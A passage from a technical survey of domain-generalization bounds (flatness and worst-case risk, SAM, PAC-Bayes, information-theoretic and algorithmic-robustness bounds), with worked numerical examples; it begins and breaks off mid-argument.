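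The condition involves source labels and unlabelled target inputs, so the engineer can test it from data. If training can only achieve the condition on the source domain, the bound gains the term $\mathrm{disc}_h(S,T)$ but still excludes the source risk. If there is no shift and the best model in the class has a risk of 5%, the joint error is 10%. For that model, the older bound gives 15% and the new one gives 10% plus $\epsilon$. Stavropoulos also notes that estimating a discrepancy can be computationally intractable even for simple classes.

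All these model-dependent divergences depend only on the model's predictions. Two settings of the weights that give the same prediction for every input get the same value, even if the loss rises steeply around one and slowly around the other. The divergences therefore avoid the rescaling problem that affects sharpness, but they also contain no information about the loss at nearby weights.

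## Bounds on the loss around the learned weights

Cha and colleagues brought nearby weights into a bound for domain generalization. They replaced the empirical risk with the highest empirical risk within a distance $\gamma$ of the learned weights:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta+\Delta).$$

The *worst-case risk* is the training loss plus the worst-case sharpness at radius $\gamma$. Two networks that both misclassify 1% of the training images can have very different worst-case risks. If one network's error stays below 5% everywhere within the radius, its worst-case risk is at most 5%. The other network's worst-case risk might be 60% if some small perturbation of its weights greatly increases its error.

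### The covering argument

Take $I$ source domains with $m$ training examples in total, and a loss between 0 and 1. The first theorem of Cha and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ in the weight space $\Theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S^{\gamma}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}_i,\mathcal{D}_T)+\max_{k\le N}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

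The divergence $\mathrm{Div}$ is twice the total variation distance between a source domain and the target. $N$ is the number of small balls that cover the weight space, and $v_k$ is the VC dimension of the models in ball $k$. For a network with $p$ weights, the theorem sets $N=(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma)^p$, rounded up, where $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the largest distance between two points in the weight space.

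The proof first bounds the source risk. Cover $\Theta$ with balls of radius $\gamma/2$, and in each ball let $\theta_k$ be the weights with the highest true source risk. These $N$ weight vectors depend on the source distribution but not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. If each may fail with probability $\delta/N$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of them has a source risk more than $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(2m)}$ above its empirical risk. Now suppose training ends at some $\theta$ in ball $k$. Then

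$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_k)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta_k)+\varepsilon\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S^{\gamma}(\theta)+\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because $\theta_k$ is the worst point in the ball. The last holds because two points in a ball of radius $\gamma/2$ are at most $\gamma$ apart, so the maximum on the right includes $\theta_k$. VC dimensions appear in the theorem by Cha and colleagues because their proof controls every model in each ball instead of only the worst one, but the conclusion does not need them.

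Cha and colleagues use the classical argument to get from source to target. They assume that a single function gives the correct label in every domain, so the model's loss on an input does not depend on the domain it came from. The target risk can then exceed the source risk by at most the total variation distance. The assumption is reasonable for PACS but not for the spam filter with a new user, where the bound needs an extra term for the disagreement between labellings. Cha and colleagues say this term is easy to add.

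Their second theorem concerns $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$, the weights with the lowest worst-case risk. Leaving out the sampling terms, it limits how far these weights are from the best possible target risk:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\lesssim\Big[\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S^{\gamma}(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta}\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)\Big]+\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}_i,\mathcal{D}_T).$$

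The proof goes from source to target for $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$ and from target back to source for the best target weights, so the bound includes the divergence twice. The bracket is zero if the training loss is at its minimum throughout some ball of radius $\gamma$. Cha and colleagues infer from this that a flat minimum gives a smaller gap on new domains.

The theorem is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems. The same reasoning also gives a bound for the weights that ordinary ERM finds. In that bound, the bracket is always zero because ERM minimizes the training loss itself. The divergence is the same, but a second copy of the classical sampling term replaces the covering term. The flat solution therefore has the smaller bound only if its bracket and the covering term add up to less than the classical term.

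### How large the covering term is

For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, suppose the weight space is ten times as wide as $\gamma$. Then $N=10^{23{,}000{,}000}$ and $\ln N$ is about 53 million. With 10,000 training examples, roughly the size of PACS, the covering term is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{23{,}000{,}000\cdot\ln 10}{10{,}000}}\approx 73,$$

for a loss that cannot exceed 1. (The appendix has $2m$ under the root where the theorem has $m$, which gives about 51.) If two solutions have worst-case risks of 5% and 60%, their bounds are therefore above 73.05 and 73.60. The bound does rank the flatter solution first, but it guarantees nothing about either.

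This term shrinks slowly with more data, reaching 1 at 53 million labelled examples and 0.1 at 5.3 billion. A larger $\gamma$ also shrinks it by reducing the number of balls, but with 10,000 examples the term falls below 1 only when $\gamma$ is within about 0.04% of the diameter of the whole weight space. The worst-case risk would then be a maximum over much of the space, including many useless networks.

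Realistic radii make the problem worse. Cha and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 when they trained networks with SAM for comparison, which makes the covering term about 132 if the weight space has a diameter of 100. Even these figures are optimistic. If the weight space is a ball, $(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma)^p$ is the ratio of its volume to that of a small ball. Balls cannot fill a space without overlapping, so a real cover needs more balls than this ratio gives.

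The divergence is also at least as large as in the classical bound. With the earlier figure of 0.98 for photographs and sketches, the bound would be at least 0.98 even with unlimited training data and a perfectly flat minimum.

### Flatness and shift in separate terms

Another objection, which would apply even if every term were small, is that the bound adds two terms that do not interact (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022, *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). The worst-case risk depends on the source data and the learned weights, and the divergence depends only on the two domains. Lowering the worst-case risk from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore lowers the bound by 0.2, whether the target is identical to the source or completely different.

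The part of the proof that relates source risk to target risk does not involve $\gamma$. The proof introduces $\gamma$ only when it replaces the unknown source risk with the worst-case risk. Flatness therefore helps with the sampling gap, as it would if there were no domain shift.

The theorem also differs from the geometric argument for flat minima. In that argument, a sideways shift of $s$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12cs^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, so flatness matters more when the shift is larger. The bound of Cha and colleagues contains no such product of curvature and shift. Their theorem is compatible with the geometric argument but doesn't prove it.

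Ramé and colleagues propose a different account of why weight averaging works on new domains. They consider the mean of the weights from $M$ training runs and decompose its expected squared error on the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_{\mathrm{avg}})\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_T}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

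The bias is the difference between the correct label and the prediction averaged over all possible runs. The variance measures how much individual runs vary around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate from it together. The last term is small when the weights are close to their mean, where averaging weights is nearly the same as averaging predictions. If the variance on the target is 0.2 and the covariance is 0.1, averaging 20 runs reduces their combined contribution from 0.2 to 0.105.

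For very wide networks with nearly unrelated training examples, Ramé and colleagues prove that the variance grows as the target inputs move away from the source inputs. Weight averaging reduces this variance, so its effect is tied to the shift in a way that the flatness bound does not capture. Averaging does not reduce the bias, which grows when the relation between inputs and labels changes. The decomposition has no curvature term, so it explains the success of weight averaging without using flatness.

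*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats each domain as a random draw from a distribution over domains, so source domains play the role of training examples. Its bound depends on how close the domains are to a common reference distribution in the space of learned features. The part of the bound that concerns new domains includes the geometric curvature of that space rather than the curvature of the loss. The bound does not involve perturbing the weights.

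### A sharpness bound for SAM under shift

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put sharpness and the Wasserstein distance $W$ into one bound. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times any change in the input, the label or the weights. Their theorem allows different weights in the two domains. For a model that goes from source to target unchanged, it becomes

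$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)+\mathcal{S}_T^{\rho}(\theta)+O\big(W(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T)\big)+O\!\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{p\ln(\|\theta\|^2/\rho^2)+\ln(n/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_T^{\rho}(\theta)$ is the largest rise in *target* risk within radius $\rho$ of the weights, whereas SAM lowers sharpness on the source data. Measuring sharpness on the target requires labelled target examples, and with those one could estimate the target risk directly. The theorem also assumes that random noise in the weights raises the target risk on average. This is plausible near a minimum of the target risk, but training on the source data may not end near one.

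A bigger weakness is that the sharpness term is unnecessary. Partway through the proof, the Lipschitz assumption gives the usual Wasserstein bound, with a constant $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)+c\,W(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T).$$

The inequality in the middle of the proof is already a complete bound. The theorem adds sharpness and a sampling term, neither of which can be negative. Suppose the source risk is 0.05, the Wasserstein term is 0.2 and the target sharpness is 0.1. The inequality gives 0.25, while the theorem gives at least 0.35. Even if the sharpness were zero, the theorem would still give at least 0.25. The constant $c$ is also the same for all weights, so SAM does not reduce the shift term.

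Schapiro and Zhao extend the result to *gradual domain adaptation*, where a model adapts step by step through intermediate domains, using its own predictions as labels. One of their datasets is a series of school portraits in chronological order, with each domain slightly later than the one before. Their bound adds the average sharpness once for every step. One of their experiments on rotated digits has 50 steps, so if the hidden constant is 1, an average sharpness of only 0.02 adds 1 to the bound.

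They acknowledge that, for gradual adaptation, their bound has the same asymptotic rate as an earlier one without sharpness and is looser for finite samples. The main limitation they name is the mismatch between this theory and the consistent accuracy gains they measured for SAM. Their current argument applies to every classifier in the model class, so they conjecture that a tighter bound would have to analyse the particular solution SAM finds, for example SAM's tendency to learn simpler features.

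### PAC-Bayes: the average loss over nearby weights

The highest loss within a radius of the learned weights is a pessimistic summary of the loss nearby. PAC-Bayes bounds use an average loss instead. They apply to a model whose weights are drawn at random from a probability distribution that the engineer chooses after training.

Before seeing any data, the engineer fixes a distribution $P$ over weights, the *prior*, such as Gaussian noise around the starting weights $\theta_0$. After training, the engineer picks a second distribution $Q$, the *posterior*, such as Gaussian noise around the learned weights. (Despite the name, $Q$ does not have to come from Bayes' rule.) The price of moving from one to the other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which is zero if they are identical and grows as $Q$ concentrates where $P$ had little probability. In a standard version, with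 probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If both distributions are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight and centres $\theta$ and $\theta_0$, the KL divergence between them is $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Increasing $\sigma$ reduces this term, because wide distributions overlap even if their centres are some way apart. But it also raises the average training loss, by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\mathrm{tr}(H)$ at a minimum, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. A flat minimum has a small trace, so it allows a larger $\sigma$ for the same increase in loss.

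Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and training on 10,000 examples moves them a distance of 10. At a flat minimum where the Hessian has a trace of 4, adding noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to the weights raises the average training loss by 0.02. The KL divergence is $10^2/(2\sigma^2)=5{,}000$, and the square-root term in the bound is about 0.5. At a sharp minimum with a trace of 400, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ is enough to raise the loss by 0.02. The KL divergence is then 500,000, and the square-root term is about 5. Even if both solutions have the same training error, only the flat one gets a bound below 1. The engineer has to fix $\sigma$ in advance or add a small logarithmic term to the bound for trying several values.

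This is much the same idea as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument from description length, since weights that tolerate noise can be specified with fewer digits. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes in 2017 to get the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network.

The theorem that motivates SAM, which Schapiro and Zhao use for their sampling term, starts from PAC-Bayes but gives up most of this advantage. It replaces the average loss under noise with the worst loss within radius $\rho$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt p$, so it stays near the radius only if $\sigma$ is about $\rho/\sqrt p$. With a prior centred at zero and the best choice of its width, the KL divergence is then

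$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac p2\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\Big).$$

For 23 million weights whose total length is ten times $\rho$, this is again about 53 million. With 10,000 examples the square root is about 51, the same as the covering term in the appendix of Cha and colleagues. Both proofs, though they look quite different, include a term for locating all $p$ weights to within the same radius. The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter when it keeps the average loss under random noise, because noise of a given length usually raises the loss far less than the worst perturbation of that length.

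The bounds above apply to a single domain. The simplest extension to a second domain adds the total variation distance between the two, which limits the rise in risk for every model and therefore for the average over $Q$. In the extended bound, training affects the sampling term, through the width and position of the posterior, but not the shift term.

### Disagreement between models drawn from the posterior

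Pascal Germain and colleagues found a way to make the shift term depend on the posterior too, in their PAC-Bayes work on domain adaptation. Consider a classifier with two possible answers, such as dog or horse, and draw two models independently from $Q$. On any input, either both are right, both are wrong, or exactly one is wrong, in which case they disagree. Adding up the errors of the two models therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice. Let $\mathcal{L}(Q)$ be the average risk of a model from $Q$, $\mathrm{dis}(Q)$ the probability that the two models disagree, and $e(Q)$ the probability that both are wrong. In any domain,

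$$\mathcal{L}(Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}(Q)+e(Q).$$

Writing this once for the source and once for the target, and subtracting, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_T(Q)\le\mathcal{L}_S(Q)+\tfrac12\big|\mathrm{dis}_T(Q)-\mathrm{dis}_S(Q)\big|+\big|e_T(Q)-e_S(Q)\big|.$$

The difference in disagreement is called the *domain disagreement*. It has the same form as the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues, but it averages over pairs of hypotheses from the posterior instead of taking the worst pair in the whole class. Estimating it requires only unlabelled images.

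For example, suppose two models from the posterior disagree on 4% of photographs and 30% of sketches, and are both wrong on 3% of photographs and 20% of sketches. The source risk is $2+3=5\%$ and the target risk is $15+20=35\%$. Of the 30-point difference, 13 points come from the domain disagreement, which the engineer could detect without labels for the sketches, and 17 come from shared errors, which require labels to detect.

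Training affects both parts of this bound because the posterior determines both the KL divergence in the sampling terms and how much the drawn models disagree in each domain. A flat minimum on the source helps directly with the sampling terms. It also keeps disagreement on the source low, since two models that are rarely wrong on photographs rarely disagree about them. But it does not limit how much the same models disagree about sketches. That would require the separate property of stable predictions on target inputs when the weights change.

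The bound is also uninformative when the posterior $Q$ is very narrow. If all the models drawn from $Q$ make the same predictions, they never disagree in either domain, so the domain disagreement is zero. The shared error in each domain then equals the risk, and the bound reduces to $\mathcal{L}_T\le\mathcal{L}_S+|\mathcal{L}_T-\mathcal{L}_S|$, which always holds. A small domain disagreement is therefore a good sign only if the posterior is wide enough for its models to differ.

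### Information-theoretic bounds for noisy gradient descent

Randomized training already produces a distribution over weights, so one can also analyse that distribution directly. Information-theoretic bounds depend on how much the learned weights $W$ reveal about the training data. If the weights would be much the same whichever examples were collected, training cannot have overfitted those examples by much. Peng and colleagues describe such bounds as PAC-Bayes bounds with the best possible prior. The bounds limit the average gap over training samples and training runs, so they do not guarantee a small gap for any particular network.

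Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, cover several bounds under domain shift with one theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of them is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_T(W)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(W)\big]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(I(W;Z_i)+\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}_S\|\mathcal{D}_T)\big)},$$

where the mutual information $I(W;Z_i)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the $i$-th training example. The optimizer affects the mutual information, while the KL divergence between the domains is fixed. The two share a square root, but the interaction runs the wrong way for a theory of robustness: a given reduction in mutual information lowers the bound *less* when the shift is large.

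The KL divergence is also very sensitive to inputs that are common in the source and rare in the target. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with data made up of ones and zeros, where ones have probability 0.6 in the source and 0.01 in the target. The KL divergence is then about 2.09, and the shift alone brings the bound to 1.02, which is vacuous. The total variation distance between the same two distributions is 0.59.

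For this reason, Liu and colleagues use total variation when they turn to a specific training method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD is gradient descent on one example at a time, with Gaussian noise added to the weights at every step. Let $\eta_t$ be the step size at step $t$, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $L$ the steepest slope of the loss as the weights change. For each example, add up $\eta_t^2L^2/\sigma_t^2$ over the steps that use it, and call the sum $a_i$. Then

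$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_T(W)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(W)\big]\le\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\Big\{\tfrac12\sqrt{a_i},\ \sqrt{1-e^{-a_i/2}}\Big\}\Big].$$

The fraction $\eta_tL/\sigma_t$ is the ratio of the largest effect one example can have on a step to the noise that hides it. The number of weights does not appear, and the sampling term never exceeds 1. With a step size of 0.01, a slope of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and ten uses of each example, $a_i$ is 0.1 and the sampling term is about 0.16.

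That figure depends on an unrealistic amount of noise. Ten passes over 10,000 examples take 100,000 steps, and noise of 0.1 per step would scatter each weight with a standard deviation of about 32 unless the gradients counteracted it. Noise of 0.0001 reduces the scatter to an acceptable 0.03, but $a_i$ rises to 100,000 and the sampling term is almost 1. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) notes that adding noise makes the analysis easier but changes the learning algorithm and may harm training.

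The optimizer affects this bound only through the sampling term. The bound does not depend on curvature, because $L$ limits the slope over all weights, not just near the minimum that training reached. Two SGLD runs with the same settings therefore get the same bound even if one ends in a flat region and the other in a sharp one.

Theorists can avoid harming the model by adding noise only in the proof. They compare the real weights with an imaginary, noisier copy, which contains less information about the training data, and add a penalty for the difference in loss between the two. This penalty depends on curvature. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 along a direction of curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.005, while along a direction of curvature 0.01 the same rise allows a standard deviation of 1. A good proof therefore has most of the noise along the flat directions, where it can hide a lot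 of information without raising the loss much.

Peng and colleagues showed that older bounds of this type made too little use of flatness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. Smaller batches gave a smaller generalization gap, but an earlier bound by Wang and Mao increased, because one of its terms depends on the variance of the gradients along the whole training path. Peng and colleagues let the imaginary noise adapt to each trained network and its Hessian. Their bound is low if the final weights from repeated training runs vary almost entirely along flat directions. It followed the actual gap as batch size changed and exceeded it by only a few percent. Because the bound depends on the curvature of the true risk as well as that of the training loss, it works better as an explanation of generalization than as a guarantee computed from training data.

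All of those experiments drew training and test data from one distribution. Liu and colleagues extend bounds on the sampling gap to a new domain by adding the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and the same method works for this bound. For photographs and sketches, the result would include a tight estimate of the sampling gap that depends on flatness, but the distance would add about 0.98 regardless of the optimizer.

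## Bounds that divide the data space into cells

Total variation distance can reach its maximum after a change that hardly matters to a classifier, such as a new camera that makes every pixel slightly brighter. Zou and colleagues compare domains more coarsely, by dividing the space of labelled examples into cells and counting how many examples from each domain fall into each cell. Because these counts ignore differences within a cell, their bound also includes a constant $\epsilon$ that limits how much the trained model's loss varies there.

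### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, introduced the idea for a single domain and called it *algorithmic robustness*. Divide the space of labelled examples into $K$ cells $C_1,\dots,C_K$ that do not overlap. A model trained on a sample $S$ has *robustness constant* $\epsilon$ if, for every training example $s$ and every possible example $z$ in the same cell,

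$$|\ell_\theta(s)-\ell_\theta(z)|\le\epsilon.$$

In PACS, a cell might contain all images labelled "horse" whose pixel values lie in certain narrow ranges. If a training photograph in that cell has a loss of 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, every other image in the cell has a loss between 0.05 and 0.15, including images outside the training sample. The engineer has to choose the cells without looking at the training sample, but $\epsilon$ depends on the trained model.

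A classifier with a wide margin is robust in this sense. Suppose its decision boundary is always more than a distance $\gamma$ from the nearest training image, and each cell is at most $\gamma$ wide and contains only one label. Then all images that share a cell with a training image get the same prediction as that image, so $\epsilon$ is zero for the error rate. A robust classifier can still be inaccurate. One that predicts "dog" for every image also has $\epsilon=0$, with only one cell per label, and its mistakes appear in the training error.

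If the loss is 0 or 1, $\epsilon$ is also 0 or 1, and a single training image whose cell straddles the decision boundary can make it 1. Xu and Mannor therefore prove a bound under a relaxed condition, *pseudo-robustness*, in which some training examples may exceed the limit. If 5% of them do and the others have $\epsilon=0$, the bound grows by 0.05 instead of 1.

Robustness limits the sampling gap because each training loss is a good guide to the losses elsewhere in its cell. What remains uncertain is how much of the distribution each cell contains. Let $p_S(C_i)$ be the probability of cell $i$ in the source domain, and $n_i(S)$ the number of the $n$ training examples that fall into it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

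$$\sum_{i}\big|p_S(C_i)-n_i(S)/n\big|\le r_\delta,\qquad r_\delta=\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term $K\ln 2$ is there because the proof has to cover all $2^K$ ways of combining cells. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the bound of Xu and Mannor is then

$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)+\epsilon+M\,r_\delta.$$

The bound contains neither the number of weights nor the size of the model class. Xu and Mannor conjectured that a similar bound would hold when training and test data come from slightly different distributions, with an extra term for the difference. Zou and colleagues proved a bound of this kind.

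### Deriving the bound for a new domain

Write $\bar\ell_{S,i}$ and $\bar\ell_{T,i}$ for the model's average loss on source and target examples in cell $i$. Each risk is the sum of these averages, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. Adding and subtracting $\bar\ell_{T,i}\,p_S(C_i)$ in every cell gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_T-\mathcal{L}_S&=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\bar\ell_{T,i}\,p_T(C_i)-\bar\ell_{S,i}\,p_S(C_i)\big]\\
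&=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar\ell_{T,i}\big[p_T(C_i)-p_S(C_i)\big]}_{\text{shift between cells}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_S(C_i)\big[\bar\ell_{T,i}-\bar\ell_{S,i}\big]}_{\text{shift within cells}}.
\end{aligned}$$

If the loss varies by at most $\epsilon$ within each cell, the within-cell sum is at most $\epsilon$, because the probabilities $p_S(C_i)$ add up to 1.

The between-cell sum contains unknown probabilities. Zou and colleagues replace them with frequencies from the training sample and from a target sample of the same size. Each replacement costs at most $M\,r_{\delta/2}$, where each of the two samples has a probability of at most $\delta/2$ of being too unrepresentative. Since no loss exceeds $M$,

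$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar\ell_{T,i}\big[p_T(C_i)-p_S(C_i)\big]\le M\,d(S,\widehat{T})+2M\,r_{\delta/2},\qquad d(S,\widehat{T})=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{n_i(S)}{n}-\frac{n_i(\widehat{T})}{n}\right|.$$

The last step is to replace the source risk with the training loss. The single-domain bound does this at a cost of another $\epsilon$ and another $M\,r_{\delta/2}$. Adding everything up gives the theorem: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

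$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)+M\,d(S,\widehat{T})+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Take three cells that contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the source sample and 40%, 30% and 30% of the target sample. The distance is $0.1+0+0.1=0.2$. With a training loss of 0.05, $\epsilon=0.05$, $M=1$, 10,000 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the bound is

$$0.05+0.2+2\cdot0.05+3\sqrt{\frac{6\ln2+2\ln40}{10{,}000}}\approx0.05+0.2+0.1+0.10=0.45.$$

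Now suppose the target images are all slightly brighter, but each stays in its original cell. The cell frequencies are then the same in both domains, so the distance is zero and the bound falls to 0.25. Movement within cells does not change the bound, because the bound already includes $\epsilon$ for the largest change in loss that such movement could cause. It includes $\epsilon$ even when there is no shift.

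How much a shift adds to the distance depends on where the cell boundaries are. Suppose each example is a single number and the cells are 0.1 wide. If every source example is at 0.09 and every target example is at 0.11, the shift is only 0.02 but the distance is 2, its maximum. If the examples instead all move from 0.11 to 0.19, the shift is four times as large but the distance is zero. A Wasserstein bound does not have this problem. The bound in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) includes the Wasserstein distance times the steepest slope of the loss, so with a slope of 1 the two shifts would add 0.02 and 0.08. It also includes a sampling term and the difference between the lowest losses achievable in the two domains.

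### A shorter proof with a smaller bound

One step of the derivation needs more than the definition of robustness provides. The definition only compares training examples with other examples, while the within-cell sum compares a source average with a target average. If a cell contains a training example, both averages are within $\epsilon$ of its loss, so they can differ by up to $2\epsilon$. If it contains none, the definition doesn't limit the difference. Zou and colleagues later define $\epsilon$ over any two examples in a cell, which makes the step valid but places a stronger requirement on the model.

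The theorem is nevertheless true under the original definition. To see this, skip the source risk and compare the target risk directly with the training loss. Let $\hat\ell_i$ be the average training loss in cell $i$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_T-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar\ell_{T,i}\left[p_T(C_i)-\frac{n_i(S)}{n}\right]+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i(S)}{n}\big[\bar\ell_{T,i}-\hat\ell_i\big].$$

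In the right-hand sum, cells without training examples have zero weight. The definition covers the comparison of target losses with training losses in every other cell, so the sum is at most $\epsilon$.

In the left-hand sum, the brackets add up to zero, because any share that some cells gain, others lose. The worst case is that the growing cells have loss $M$ and the shrinking ones have loss 0. The sum is therefore at most $M/2$ times the total change in shares. Replacing the target probabilities with frequencies gives

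$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)+\frac M2\,d(S,\widehat{T})+\epsilon+\frac M2\,r_\delta.$$

The distance and robustness terms are half as large as in the theorem, and the sampling term is less than a sixth as large. In the three-cell example, the bound falls from 0.45 to about 0.22. The source sample does not have to be random, since the proof uses only its observed frequencies.

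### More cells or a larger $\epsilon$

Smaller cells usually reduce $\epsilon$ but increase $K$. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes this trade-off and notes that robustness bounds are generally not tight, because the number of cells can be large.

The trade-off is mildest in one dimension. Suppose each example is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most as much as the example does. With $K$ equal cells, $\epsilon$ is at most $1/K$. For 10,000 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the robustness and sampling terms of the theorem sum to 0.34 with 10 cells, 0.27 with 25 and 0.38 with 100. The sum is smallest at around 25 cells. Small cells have a further disadvantage, because splitting a cell can increase the distance term by revealing a difference between the domains, but can never reduce it.

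With 20 numbers per example, no such grid works. Leaving every range whole allows $\epsilon=1$. Halving each range lowers this limit only to 0.5 but creates about a million cells, which raises the sampling term to 36. Even the shorter proof gives 6. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a grid with cells 0.1 wide in every pixel has $10^{784}$ cells. In general, getting the theorem's sampling term below 1 takes about 12.5 examples per cell from each domain, and getting it below 0.1 takes about 1,250.

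Xu and Mannor give a version of the bound that lets the engineer choose the number of cells, $K$, after training. It replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(K(K+1)/\delta)$, which loosens the bound slightly. For 1,000 cells, the change adds about 28 to a numerator of about 1,390. The engineer must still fix in advance which cells go with each value of $K$.

For a neural network, the guaranteed value of $\epsilon$ can also be very large. Xu and Mannor bound it using the size of the weights. If the absolute weights going into each unit add up to at most $\alpha$, and the activation function has a slope of at most 1, a change in the input can grow by up to a factor of $\alpha$ in each layer, regardless of the number of units. With $\alpha=2$ and ten layers, the factor is 1,024. Guaranteeing $\epsilon=0.05$ would then require cells about 0.00005 wide. A trained network may be much less sensitive than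 this worst-case estimate, but the engineer would have to show this for every possible example in each occupied cell.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, made progress on the number of cells. For the worst possible distribution, a sampling term of order $\sqrt{K/n}$ cannot be improved. But real data usually fall into a small fraction of the cells. If only $N_S$ cells contain training data, their bound for a single domain replaces $M\,r_\delta$ with

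$$M\left[(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{N_S\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2N_S\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right].$$

The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) calls this significant progress but points out that the role of $\epsilon$ is unchanged.

Even the logarithm is large for whole images. With $10^{784}$ cells and 95% confidence it is about 1,809, so for 60,000 digit images the bracket is below 1 only if the images all fall into at most three cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore also tried coarser cells. They multiplied each input by a random matrix to reduce it to three numbers, then divided that three-dimensional space into small cubes. On the real datasets they tried, fewer than 30 of these cells contained training data. Zou and colleagues used the same kind of cells to test their own bound, but kept the sampling term based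 on all $K$ cells.

### The comparison on synthetic data

Each example in the test's artificial data has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either $-1$ or $1$. It also has 100 *core* features, which are noisy measurements of the label (noise variance 100), and 100 *spurious* features, which are much less noisy measurements of the attribute (noise variance 1). The attribute equals the label in 90% of the 500 training examples but in only 50% of examples in the target domain, so the spurious features don't help predict the label there.

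Zou and colleagues trained logistic regression models on varying numbers of random features computed from these data. They compared their bound with an earlier one by Zhao and colleagues, in which the sampling terms grow with the pseudo-dimension of the model class. As the models grew, the error in the worst-affected group of target examples barely changed, but the earlier bound kept rising. The new bound stayed roughly level because $K$ was 1,000 for every model size. Zou and colleagues also varied how often the attribute matched the label in training. The new bound tracked the size of the shift and stayed below the earlier one. It was also tighter than a PAC-Bayes bound based on domain disagreement.

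The new bound is still vacuous in this test. With 500 examples and 1,000 cells, its sampling term at 95% confidence is

$$3M\sqrt{\frac{2000\ln2+2\ln40}{500}}\approx5.0M,$$

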